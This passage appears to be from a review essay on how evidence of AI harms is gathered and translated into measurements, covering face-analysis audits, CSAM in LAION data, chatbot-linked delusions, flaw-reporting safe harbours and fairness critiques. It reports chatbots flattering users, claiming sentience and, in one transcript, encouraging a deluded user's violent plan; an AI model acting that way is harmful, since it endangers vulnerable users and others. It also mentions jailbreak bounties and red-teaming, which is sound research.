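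Almost nothing could be learned from the interviews about how common the harm is, because the researcher chose the ten people for having been harmed. All ten would report harm whether it affects half of users or one in a million. Even a random sample of ten users would give only a rough estimate. If three described the harm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%. If none did, the harm could still affect a quarter of users, because a random sample of ten would include no cases of a problem that common about one time in eighteen (0.75 to the tenth power is 0.056).

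Interviews and experiments work best in sequence, and either can come first. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting partly because users of companion apps had reported distress when a service failed or changed. In their trial, 15.8% of people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version of the model felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. The trial data don't show why, but interviews with a dozen of those participants might.

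### Measurement theory in machine learning's own venues

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) argues that "reasoning" and "harmful output" can't be observed directly either. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and 17 of its 20 authors worked at Microsoft Research. One was Alexandra Chouldechova, who had proved one of the incompatibility results about COMPAS.

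Researchers have adapted a framework from political science with four levels. Suppose a company wants to know how often a chatbot demeans social groups. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by that. Researchers narrow it to a *systematized concept* by choosing the groups and listing what counts as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They then build *measurement instruments*, such as guidelines for human annotators, and apply them to a sample of the chatbot's output to get *measurements*. Finally, they check the result for several kinds of validity. A colleague might point out, for example, that the list omits common slurs.

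In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) complained that machine learning researchers seem to go straight from a vague concept to a measurement instrument, without first defining the concept explicitly. Many users of the COMPAS data also skipped this step when they treated arrest as reoffending. Outsiders lose most when it is skipped, because the definition is where someone who can't program could object. But a company that invites people to discuss a definition can still ignore them. The paper offers an argument with worked examples, and doesn't test whether evaluations designed the way it recommends predict harm any better.

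Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well existing benchmarks meet such standards. They searched 46,114 papers from six conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark that reuses a school mathematics exam that bans calculators, for instance, tests a model only on numbers that the examiners chose to be easy.

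When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52), so the exact percentages are uncertain. A benchmark can also be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. Still, the gap between 16% and good practice is too large for coding errors to explain, and any machine learning researcher can check a complaint about missing error bars.

Other researchers soon took up the subject. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the standard idea from psychology that tests of the same ability should agree with one another more than with tests of different abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, relies on Bean and colleagues and sensibly adds that a reported difference between models isn't necessarily noise just because statistics are missing.

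### Uptake by governments and developers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on all three kinds of work to some extent. It cites Fang's trial and the Replika study, and fairly describes the evidence on AI companions as early and mixed. It discusses sycophancy briefly and defines it narrowly, as answers that reflect a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. Cheng's preprint was four months old at the time. The report gives more prominence to the problem of validity, warning in its chapter on managing risk that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations of doubtful validity when they decide whether to release a model.

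Developers have paid some attention to emotional reliance. OpenAI staff helped to run Fang's trial, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also notes that outside researchers have little access to the data needed to study such effects. OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a problem when it withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, before either Cheng's or Rathje's preprint appeared. A later model that flatters less is therefore weak evidence that anyone acted on the research. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, would be better evidence if it included tests of how conversations affect users' judgement. So would a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, if it cited such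 an experiment as the reason for a rule.

A preference for numbers doesn't fully explain which work gets taken up, since Wallach's paper contains no experiment and still reached a leading conference, and the Replika study reached the international report. Where the authors worked fits the pattern better. Five of the seven authors on Kirk's paper were at the UK's AI Security Institute, as was at least one on Bean's, and most of those on Wallach's worked for Microsoft. Few of these people are strictly outsiders. But insiders also have practical advantages, such as access to a modified ChatGPT, so their success doesn't prove that readers judged them by their employer.

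Ease of use also affects which research developers adopt. Bean and colleagues supply a checklist, and Cheng and colleagues supply datasets and an automatic score that a developer can run on a new model without recruiting anyone. A study of Replika users offers an explanation of how people come to harm, but someone would have to turn it into a scale or a design change before an engineer could use it. If ease of use is the main reason for adoption, developers will adopt Cheng and colleagues' score for models much sooner than the live experiment on people.

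The work that AI safety researchers accepted most readily also addressed questions they were already asking. Flattery corrupts the ratings that companies use to train models, and an invalid benchmark can mislead a company about whether its model is dangerous. An AI safety researcher has reason to care about both without being particularly interested in loneliness or broken friendships. This explanation is hard to separate from the other two, because insiders know the field's questions and build tools to answer them. A useful test would be how the field responds to a rigorous trial by academics with no ties to an AI lab, on a harm that has no bearing on training or control.

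## Audits and incident reports by independent researchers and users

Auditors and users usually start from something that has already gone wrong with a product. Three of their complaints got attention in different ways. An audit embarrassed companies that sold face analysis software. Two studies reported abusive material in a family of image datasets, but the makers withdrew the data only after the second. Cases of people who had become deluded during long chatbot conversations reached newspapers and courts before researchers had read many of the transcripts. Mostly companies and dataset builders, rather than AI safety researchers, had to respond.

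### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini (2019), a doctoral student at MIT, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that face analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. One failure is weak evidence about a product, so she had already run a proper test with Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament and graded skin type on a scale from dermatology. The highest error rate for any program was 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.7% on darker-skinned women. VentureBeat gives the highest rates for the other two groups as 7% for lighter-skinned women and 12% for darker-skinned men. A company that looked only at average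 accuracy would have missed most of these differences.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the three companies in the original audit, and added Amazon and Kairos. The first three had all released updates within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, compared with overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%.

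This looks like a natural experiment in which public criticism made companies improve. The experiment is rough because the first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, and the other three companies may already have been working on the problem. Still, it is unlikely to be a coincidence that three rivals fixed the same fault within months of the same audit.

Amazon called the follow-up misleading. According to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, the company objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and treated it as a proxy for facial recognition, which matches one face to another. It also said the results did not reflect its own extensive testing. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made the same distinction in its *Note to Press*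 (2019) and accused newspapers of confusing the two technologies.

Amazon had a point about construct validity, because police use face recognition to look for suspects, and a program that gets someone's gender wrong might still match their face correctly. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested this. Photographs with the wrong gender label were less likely to produce a false match with a stranger, the error most likely to get an innocent person arrested. But the software had more trouble matching photographs of the same person when it had got the gender right in some and wrong in others. Gender errors are therefore a poor guide to the danger of false arrest. They were still errors in a product that Amazon sold, and Amazon's own tests are weaker evidence because outsiders could not inspect them.

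*Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft both released new versions of their products in response to the audits. When the 2021 study retested Amazon's software on the original photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group was 96.7%, so the error rate had dropped from about 31% to about 3%. On another collection of photographs, accuracy for African American women was 92.9%. Amazon may have improved most on the kind of picture the auditors used, or the other collection may be harder. *Saving Face* also found notably larger disparities in gender classification at Clarifai, where nobody had publicly audited it. Companies seem to fix what auditors have measured, which is a good reason to audit more companies and to change the test from time to time.

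Buolamwini had a computer science degree and Gebru worked for one of the companies they tested, so neither was an outsider to computing. Their method also made the claim easy to check, since an engineer at IBM could run the same photographs through the same program. Asking a company to stop selling to the police was a bigger demand, and the reputation of the people asking mattered more. When 25 AI researchers asked Amazon to stop, the ACLU of Northern California, in *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*, welcomed a "uniquely authoritative voice" in a campaign that civil rights groups, consumers and shareholders had already joined. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so politics probably influenced the decision at least as much as the audits did.

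### Two warnings about LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, compiles links to web images, with their captions, for others to train AI models on. In 2021 it released LAION-400M, which has about 414 million links. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into a search page for the dataset. Words such as "aunty" and "Asian" returned pornography, and some of the images depicted rape.

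The search software might have caused these results, so the researchers also counted captions. "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, appeared in 34,516 captions. In 34% of these, a keyword such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" appeared in the caption or the image's web address. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". LAION had estimated that under 1% of the images in the whole dataset were explicit.

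These counts are rougher than they look. The letters "hot" also occur in "photo", a common word in web addresses, and Birhane and colleagues don't explain how they excluded such matches. LAION's classifier rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" entries as unlikely to be explicit. Either the classifier missed a lot of pornography or the keywords caught many innocent pictures, and someone would have to look at a sample of the images to tell which.

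Birhane and colleagues also wrote that some of the material was illegal, but gave no number or outside confirmation. They asked for a licence that would keep the data out of commercial products, but did not want LAION to withdraw the dataset. They praised its openness, since technology companies kept similar collections secret, and pointed out that researchers had continued to use three other image datasets after their makers retracted them.

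*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper introducing LAION's next dataset, credits their findings as a reason for better tagging of inappropriate content. But the new dataset was fourteen times larger, so LAION had treated a warning about collecting images on this scale mainly as a request for better labels. The paper strongly advised academic use only, while noting that the image generator Stable Diffusion was among the systems that had used subsets of the data. Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, named it an outstanding paper and mentioned its scores for detecting toxic content. Birhane (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with a part of the new dataset containing about two billion links and found that the rate of hateful content had risen by nearly 12%.

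David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who had worked in computer security and at Facebook, began looking at LAION-5B in September 2023. Thiel told Hendrix (2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*) that someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious content but could not get anyone to act. That person's sample contained no known abuse images, but it prompted Thiel to develop a better search method.

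Looking for child abuse images is itself illegal for most people, so anyone who suspected a problem had good reason not to investigate. Thiel found a way to do it without looking at any images:

1. Thiel took the links that LAION's classifier rated most likely to be explicit and sent the addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
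2. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.
3. Thiel used the confirmed cases to find similar entries in the dataset, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
4. Software from Thorn, a child safety organisation, looked for abuse images that no database yet contained, and the Canadian centre received the likeliest ones too.

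In December 2023, Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in AI training data. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected cases in a LAION dataset, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION immediately took its datasets down (LAION, 2023).

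Thiel told Hendrix that earlier evidence had been "anecdotal". That is a little unfair to Birhane and colleagues, who had counted captions, though they had not verified what the images showed. Thiel had a confirmed count of images that are illegal to keep. LAION could respond to complaints about racist and misogynistic pictures by improving its filters, but a thousand links to child abuse images put everyone who had downloaded the pictures at risk of prosecution. Stable Diffusion was also famous by then, and Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from it to make explicit images of schoolchildren.

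Academic standing explains much less. Two of the three authors in 2021 worked at universities, and Thiel's background was in security, not machine learning. Thiel did, however, have access to PhotoDNA and to people who could lawfully check the matches. The withdrawal is also an imperfect measure of whose work was taken seriously, because Birhane and colleagues had argued against withdrawal.

LAION could have acted sooner. 404 Media later reported that in 2021 someone in LAION's public chat channel answered a question about illegal material by saying there was "no guarantee all of them are out". Thiel thinks a child safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every *known* abuse image while it was assembling the data. Birhane and colleagues had given LAION enough reason to ask for that help, even though they did not have the proof.

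LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the study from Bloomberg the day before publication. Security researchers normally tell the responsible organisation first so that it can fix the fault before others exploit it. The complaint is fair, but according to Thiel, someone had already tried to get the material dealt with.

LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, after matching it against fingerprints from child protection groups and removing 2,236 links. It calls this number an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. But the number is an upper bound only for exact matches with images the groups already knew about. The matching could not detect new abuse images or known ones that had been altered even slightly. Many of the removed links were probably dead, so fewer than 2,236 still led to abuse images.

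Deleting only the illegal links would have let anyone find them by comparing the old dataset with the new one, so LAION removed at least 65 million links, most of them harmless, to hide the illegal ones. Models trained on the dataset were harder to withdraw. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway had taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 off a major hosting site, but by Thiel's estimate people had already built thousands of other models from it.

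### Delusions after long chatbot conversations

Chatbot users and their families relied on their memories and any conversations they had kept as evidence. In June 2025 the *New York Times* described people whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into conspiracy theories and false beliefs. In August it reported the death of Adam Raine, a suicidal 16-year-old who had confided in the chatbot. The same month OpenAI described changes that included pointing users to crisis lines and having human reviewers examine some threats of physical harm. Seven lawsuits against the company followed in November, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. In December 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers.

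Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, give this chronology and point out that no researcher had yet rigorously examined the transcripts. Psychiatrists had begun to document cases. Pierre and colleagues described one patient's delusions in detail, and Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Searching notes doesn't require volunteers, but it misses any chatbot use that the patient didn't mention or the psychiatrist didn't write down.

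Only users and companies have the transcripts, so researchers needed the users' help. Some users came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With their consent, it removed identifying details from their logs and passed the logs to Moore's team, which included a psychiatrist. Others answered an online survey, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The final sample was 19 people and 391,562 messages. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. One had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

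Moore and colleagues defined 28 features of a message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a language model to label messages that had them. The model labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting at sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic.

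The figures should be read with some caution. The model's agreement with the human coders was moderate (a kappa of 0.57), and for one feature, chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, it was close to chance (0.08). The paper is also inconsistent in places. It gives the share of violent messages that the chatbot encouraged as a third in some passages and as 17% in another. The lower figure may be a slip, since 16.7% is the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence. There were only 82 violent messages, though two researchers had checked each one by hand.

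Moore and colleagues selected cases of reported harm that showed signs of delusion, so the sample cannot show how common such cases are. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and no diagnoses for most participants. Some chatbot users will also develop psychosis for unrelated reasons. If 25 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year, and 100 million adults use chatbots regularly, about 25,000 users would fall ill each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 2,500 more, and a collection of a few hundred cases could not show whether that increase had happened.

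Companies can count more people, but they have the same difficulty establishing cause. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure presumably includes many people who were ill before they used the app. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm and of borderline cases with independent researchers. Including records from users who were not harmed would help most, because researchers could then test whether heavy use came before the symptoms and whether it made them more likely.

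The transcripts are much better evidence of what the chatbots wrote. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and that if he still wanted to burn them afterwards, he do it with her beside him. That reply was dangerous regardless of what had caused the delusion, and a developer doesn't need to know how common such replies are before trying to prevent them.

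AI researchers have since built on these cases. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests how chatbots behave in such conversations, cites transcript studies, first-person accounts and a growing clinical literature. The users' reports therefore reached the people who evaluate models after about a year, with help from journalists, lawyers and a support group. Someone with a similar experience but without such help would probably have waited longer.

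### Protecting evaluators and giving them somewhere to report

Many independent testers need an account with the company whose product they are testing, and the company can close it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary promises. A *legal safe harbour* would protect people from lawsuits over public-interest research if they act in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would stop companies from suspending their accounts for such research. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies should not be the only judges of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed them to be.

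Criminals can also claim to be doing research, and their requests for help with a bomb look much the same as a researcher's. One remedy in the paper is to let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers. That would help a doctoral student more than a researcher with no institution, who may need the protection most.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting faults, on which people would record the system they had tested, what it did and how to reproduce the problem. Companies would run programmes to receive these reports, and a shared centre would pass them to other developers, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models.

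AI companies have only partly adopted flaw reporting by outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered outsiders money for jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards against biological weapons, but these offers cover only dangers the companies have chosen. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass technical restrictions to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It thought that their difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from copyright law. Researchers therefore still depend on voluntary promises from companies, of the kind Longpre and colleagues had asked for.

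The proposals would have helped more in some of the three histories than in others. A technical safe harbour suits audits like *Gender Shades*, which rely on access to a commercial service. It would not have helped people who suspected that LAION's data contained abuse images, because the dataset was open and the obstacle was criminal law, which no company can waive. A shared reporting centre might have helped there by taking the first complaint seriously and warning LAION before the press did. Chatbot users already had their transcripts and needed no permission to test anything, but they needed someone to send the transcripts to. A standard form would also have to allow for harms that nobody can reproduce on demand, such as a belief that formed over several months.

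### The volume of bad reports

Anyone who opens a channel for outside reports will also receive many worthless ones. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, used to pay people who found security holes in it. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to 20. According to ITPro, some described genuine bugs but none a vulnerability, and going through them took "a good while". Stenberg ended the payments at the end of the month.

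However, *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Ending the payments removed a reason to send in guesses, and serious finders could still report bugs. But it also took away the reward for skilled people who had been doing useful work.

Maintainers can run the code to check whether a reported hole exists, but forum moderators often have no comparable test. LessWrong has received more and more submissions that appear to be AI-written. It forbids first-time writers to include any AI-generated text, while its original policy let established users do so with care. Moderators have since decided to automatically reject established users' posts too if they score too high on an AI detector. The stricter rule for newcomers was understandable, because moderators know nothing else about them, but it affected the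 people most likely to bring outside evidence. Someone who writes poor English and uses a chatbot to describe a real incident would have broken this rule.

The EA Forum (2026) first asked writers to disclose their use of AI. Some added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text that they claimed to have substantially edited. In July 2026 the forum began labelling posts automatically using Pangram, a detector its moderators had found remarkably accurate. Readers can still see labelled posts and judge them for themselves. Both forums' detectors estimate only how a post was probably written, not whether its claims are true.

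The flood of chatbot-assisted theories and the reports of delusion partly come from the same conversations. Two of the 19 people in Moore's study felt that they had to tell authorities, such as scientific institutions or the media, about their discoveries. A physicist who receives a chatbot-assisted theory of faster-than-light travel can safely reject the physics, and nobody could expect a volunteer moderator to investigate the sender's state of mind. But the conversation behind the theory may be the best evidence that a product is harming someone, and if it arrives at all, it will usually be in the kind of post that moderators have most reason to delete.

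## What is lost when harm is restated as a model measurement

A complaint about an AI system usually has to become a number before an engineer can act on it. Reports of people who became deluded while talking to chatbots, for instance, led to a test of how models behave in such conversations. A developer can run that test on every new model, which nobody could do with a pile of court filings. But it measures only the model, and five things tend to drop out along the way:

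- *The setting in which people use the system.* Error rates for COMPAS describe a score, but it is a judge who sends a defendant home or to jail.
- *The cause of the harm.* Counting wrong labels in a dataset cannot reveal that clients chose the categories and annotators merely applied them.
- *Who bears it.* A rate of fabricated references leaves out the librarian who goes looking for them.
- *Effects that build up over time.* A single conversation with a warm chatbot shows that people enjoy it, but the sadness they felt on leaving it grew over a month.
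- *Remedies other than changing the model.* No score for LAION's image filters would have suggested asking a child safety organisation to check the links.

In AI safety abstracts, as Silva and Oduro found, the people affected are often missing from the start.

### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists rely on abstraction, the deliberate omission of detail. For example, a programmer can use a function that sorts a list without knowing how it sorts. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction fails when researchers try to make algorithms fair, because fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process and the algorithm is only one part of it. They describe five traps that researchers in their own field fall into.

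The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system that ought to be fair. For example, the maker of a risk score might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level if courts use the recommended thresholds. But judges follow such scores only some of the time, and if they override them more often for one group, the guarantee can fail even though the score has not changed. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a study of Kentucky in which a risk score helped white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release, so neither an audit of the score nor a study of a single courthouse would have found the problem.

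People fall into the *portability trap* when they reuse a tool in a setting it does not fit. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and they may use the same method to predict reoffending, loan default and poor job performance. Selbst and colleagues compare this with French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa because its designers had not considered how villages there might share a generator or pay for electricity.

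The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Whether a decision is legal often depends on how someone reached it. An employer who fires a worker because of race breaks the law, but may be allowed to fire the same worker for another reason, even though the outcome is the same. Unequal outcomes can also be fair. Movva (2021) suggests in *Fairness Deconstructed* that a fair court might release poor defendants without cash bail more often than rich ones.

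The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a technology changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. Defendants may lie on the COMPAS questionnaire, for example about how many of their friends have been arrested. A score for dangerousness may also lead courts to neglect other purposes of punishment that nobody has quantified, such as rehabilitation.

Finally, the *solutionism trap* is assuming that the answer must be a technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could simply release those charged with non-violent crimes. Selbst and colleagues therefore recommend checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything.

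Selbst and colleagues' argument is mainly conceptual, so it doesn't show how often researchers fall into each trap or how much harm results. They accept that designers can't include everything, and ask them to include at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the technical ones. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) adds that people from different disciplines need abstraction to cooperate. For example, a data scientist and a caseworker at an employment office know different parts of the same system, and a simplified explanation of the model may be all they can share.

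Raman and colleagues call an abstraction *ungrounded* if it omits so much that it puts people at risk or no longer serves its stated goal. By this standard, a report on fabricated references can safely omit the librarian's name, but it must include the hours the librarian spent on them if its goal is to measure the harm to libraries.

### Fairness as a stand-in for justice

Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the work as an exercise in disillusionment, thinks the problem goes beyond poor measurement. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, one could still object to jailing people for crimes that a score predicts they will commit. Equal error rates would not resolve the objections that the state should not treat anyone this way, that defendants cannot challenge a score they don't understand, or that the score delays deeper reform.

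Hiring software is another of Narayanan's examples. Some employers screen applicants with automated personality tests, including a game that records how long a person waits before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists found that one video tool gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers use these tests mainly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build them, so the indignity of taking them falls mostly on poorer people. An audit of any single test would miss this, because the test may treat everyone who takes it alike.

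Narayanan credits the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV screener that was biased against women. The essay also concedes that nobody can easily test whether small repairs delay large reforms. Part of the argument supports wider measurement, since the journalists measured the effect of the bookshelf and a survey could establish in which occupations people have to take such tests. But no measurement could settle the objection to jailing people for predicted crimes. Narayanan would leave such questions to democratic politics, where a technical definition of fairness has no special authority.

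### Prejudice, missing concepts and ordinary doubt

A harm claim can also lose force when listeners don't believe the person making it. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses that term for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, for example, a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, even though his lawyer has shown that his disabled arm could not have caused the victim's injuries. Their prejudice leads them to sincerely disbelieve him.

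A person can be wrongly doubted without suffering testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a fellow academic, finds him listed under medical sciences and gives little weight to his opinion on a specialised question in ethics. The academic is in fact an ethicist employed by a medical department. Fricker calls this an innocent error, and says that if the web search had been careless, the error would have been only a stupid one. She sees nothing wrong in trusting a medic less than an ethicist about ethics. By the same reasoning, a machine learning researcher may trust a librarian less than a colleague about why a model fabricates references, but it would be different if the researcher also doubted the librarian's account of the library.

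Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of women whose bosses harassed them before the term "sexual harassment" existed. No individual has to be at fault, but Fricker's definition does require prejudice in the way society forms its shared concepts, usually because the people affected have had little part in forming them. A missing word is therefore not always an injustice, since any new harm goes without a name for a while.

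Ordinary doubt is about the evidence, so it should stay the same when the speaker changes and shrink when the evidence improves. Prejudice, on Fricker's account, resists counter-evidence. This suggests a test for testimonial injustice:

1. Ask the doubter what evidence would settle the matter.
2. Ask whether the doubter would demand as much from a colleague who made the same claim with the same data.
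3. Supply the evidence and see whether the doubt goes away.

LAION withdrew its data once experts had confirmed the abuse images, so by the last step its conduct looks like ordinary doubt. That does not excuse its failure to look sooner, which can be negligent even without prejudice. The test can also mislead, since a doubter may find a real second flaw after the speaker has fixed the first. A series of new demands that colleagues never face is better evidence of prejudice than any single demand.

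To identify hermeneutical injustice, a listener has to establish whether the account is unclear or the listener's own categories are too few. The listener can ask several people to describe the experience separately, in their own words. If their accounts are detailed and agree, but fit none of the available categories, the categories need changing. The posts by Replika users who felt obliged to look after their chatbot show that a concept was missing, but not that prejudice was the reason. If the accounts remain vague or contradict one another, doubt is reasonable. A listener who still cannot tell can look for more evidence and reserve judgement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends.

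### Undone science

Sometimes the evidence a doubter asks for does not exist because nobody has funded the research. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009) use the title phrase for research that social movements or civil society groups think would benefit many people, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored.

In one of their cases, people in Louisiana and California who lived beside refineries and chemical plants suspected that the fumes were making them ill. They collected air in cheap devices called buckets, often during a flare or an accident, and had it analysed by the same laboratory method that regulators used, so their results were comparable with official ones. In Norco, Louisiana, Shell began its own monitoring after residents documented high concentrations of toxic chemicals.

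The official standard also gave experts a reason to dismiss the samples. A bucket sample takes minutes to collect, but Louisiana's limits apply to averages over eight hours or a year. When activists announced that benzene near one refinery had reached 29 times the legal limit, officials could correctly reply that a short sample cannot show a breach. Suppose the air held 29 times an eight-hour limit for ten minutes and was clean for the remaining 470. The average would be 29 × 10 / 480, or about 0.6 times the limit, and the refinery would be within the law. The residents wanted to know whether such peaks damage health, but Shell's programme could not be used to find out because it was designed around long-term averages.

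Some missing research may be impossible to do. Regulators in the United States and Canada judged chlorinated chemicals one at a time. Critics said nobody could ever test the tens of thousands in existence, and wanted regulators to presume the whole class dangerous. The industry objected that each product has its own properties. People who study AI's effects on its users face a milder version of the testing problem, because companies often replace a model before anyone can finish a long trial of it.

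A more avoidable obstacle in computing research is the expectation that a study of a harm will also offer a solution. The *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) describes "consistent pushback" against work that doesn't. It argues that mapping harms is valuable in itself and that the affected communities should lead the work. Requiring a solution is a poor way to choose which studies to fund, because it excludes people who can document a harm but cannot repair the system that caused it. Funders do still have to choose, since they cannot pay for every study and a group's suspicion may be wrong.

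### The case for translation

The residents with buckets had good reasons to want numbers. A measurement lets a sceptic check a claim without first deciding whether to trust the person who made it, so prejudice has less effect. IBM's engineers could check *Gender Shades* regardless of what they thought of the auditors.

Measurement also shows how far a problem extends. Without counts of fabricated references, a company could have blamed a few unlucky readers.

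Numbers can also expose a conflict that ordinary language hides. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute appealed to fairness, and algebra showed that their definitions of it conflicted. Narayanan criticises fairness metrics but recommends more work that puts numbers on such choices. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score can identify people that dangerous. Answers to hypothetical questions are an uncertain guide to what liberty is worth, and another method might give a different result. Still, anyone who says that courts must "balance" liberty and safety now has to state how much risk of crime would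 justify a given time in jail.

### One report, translated twice

Suppose a librarian at a small archive complains to an AI company that readers keep asking for letters a chatbot has invented. Each search takes about 40 minutes, and some readers accuse the archive of hiding documents. An engineer asks the model for 1,000 references to archival documents, finds that 80 are fabricated and files the complaint as follows:

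> The model fabricates 8% of archival references.

Anyone can check this figure and compare it with those for other models, but it doesn't show the effect on the archive. If the next model fabricates 4% of its references instead of 8%, the company will probably consider the complaint resolved. But if the chatbot has also become more popular, and readers now bring the archive 3,000 of its references a year instead of 1,000, the number of fabricated ones has risen from 80 to 120, and the archive has 50% more work.

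A better translation would keep the rate and add what the librarian knows:

Without web search, the model fabricates 8% of archival references (80 of 1,000). At one archive, staff could not find the documents named in 60 requests in March, up from 40 in February, and spent 40 hours looking. Readers said they got the references in 45 of the 60 requests from a chatbot; the source of the rest is unknown. Some readers accused the archive of withholding documents. We do not know why the model fabricates these references. Possible remedies include retraining it, warning users that it has not checked a catalogue, and helping archives pay for searches.

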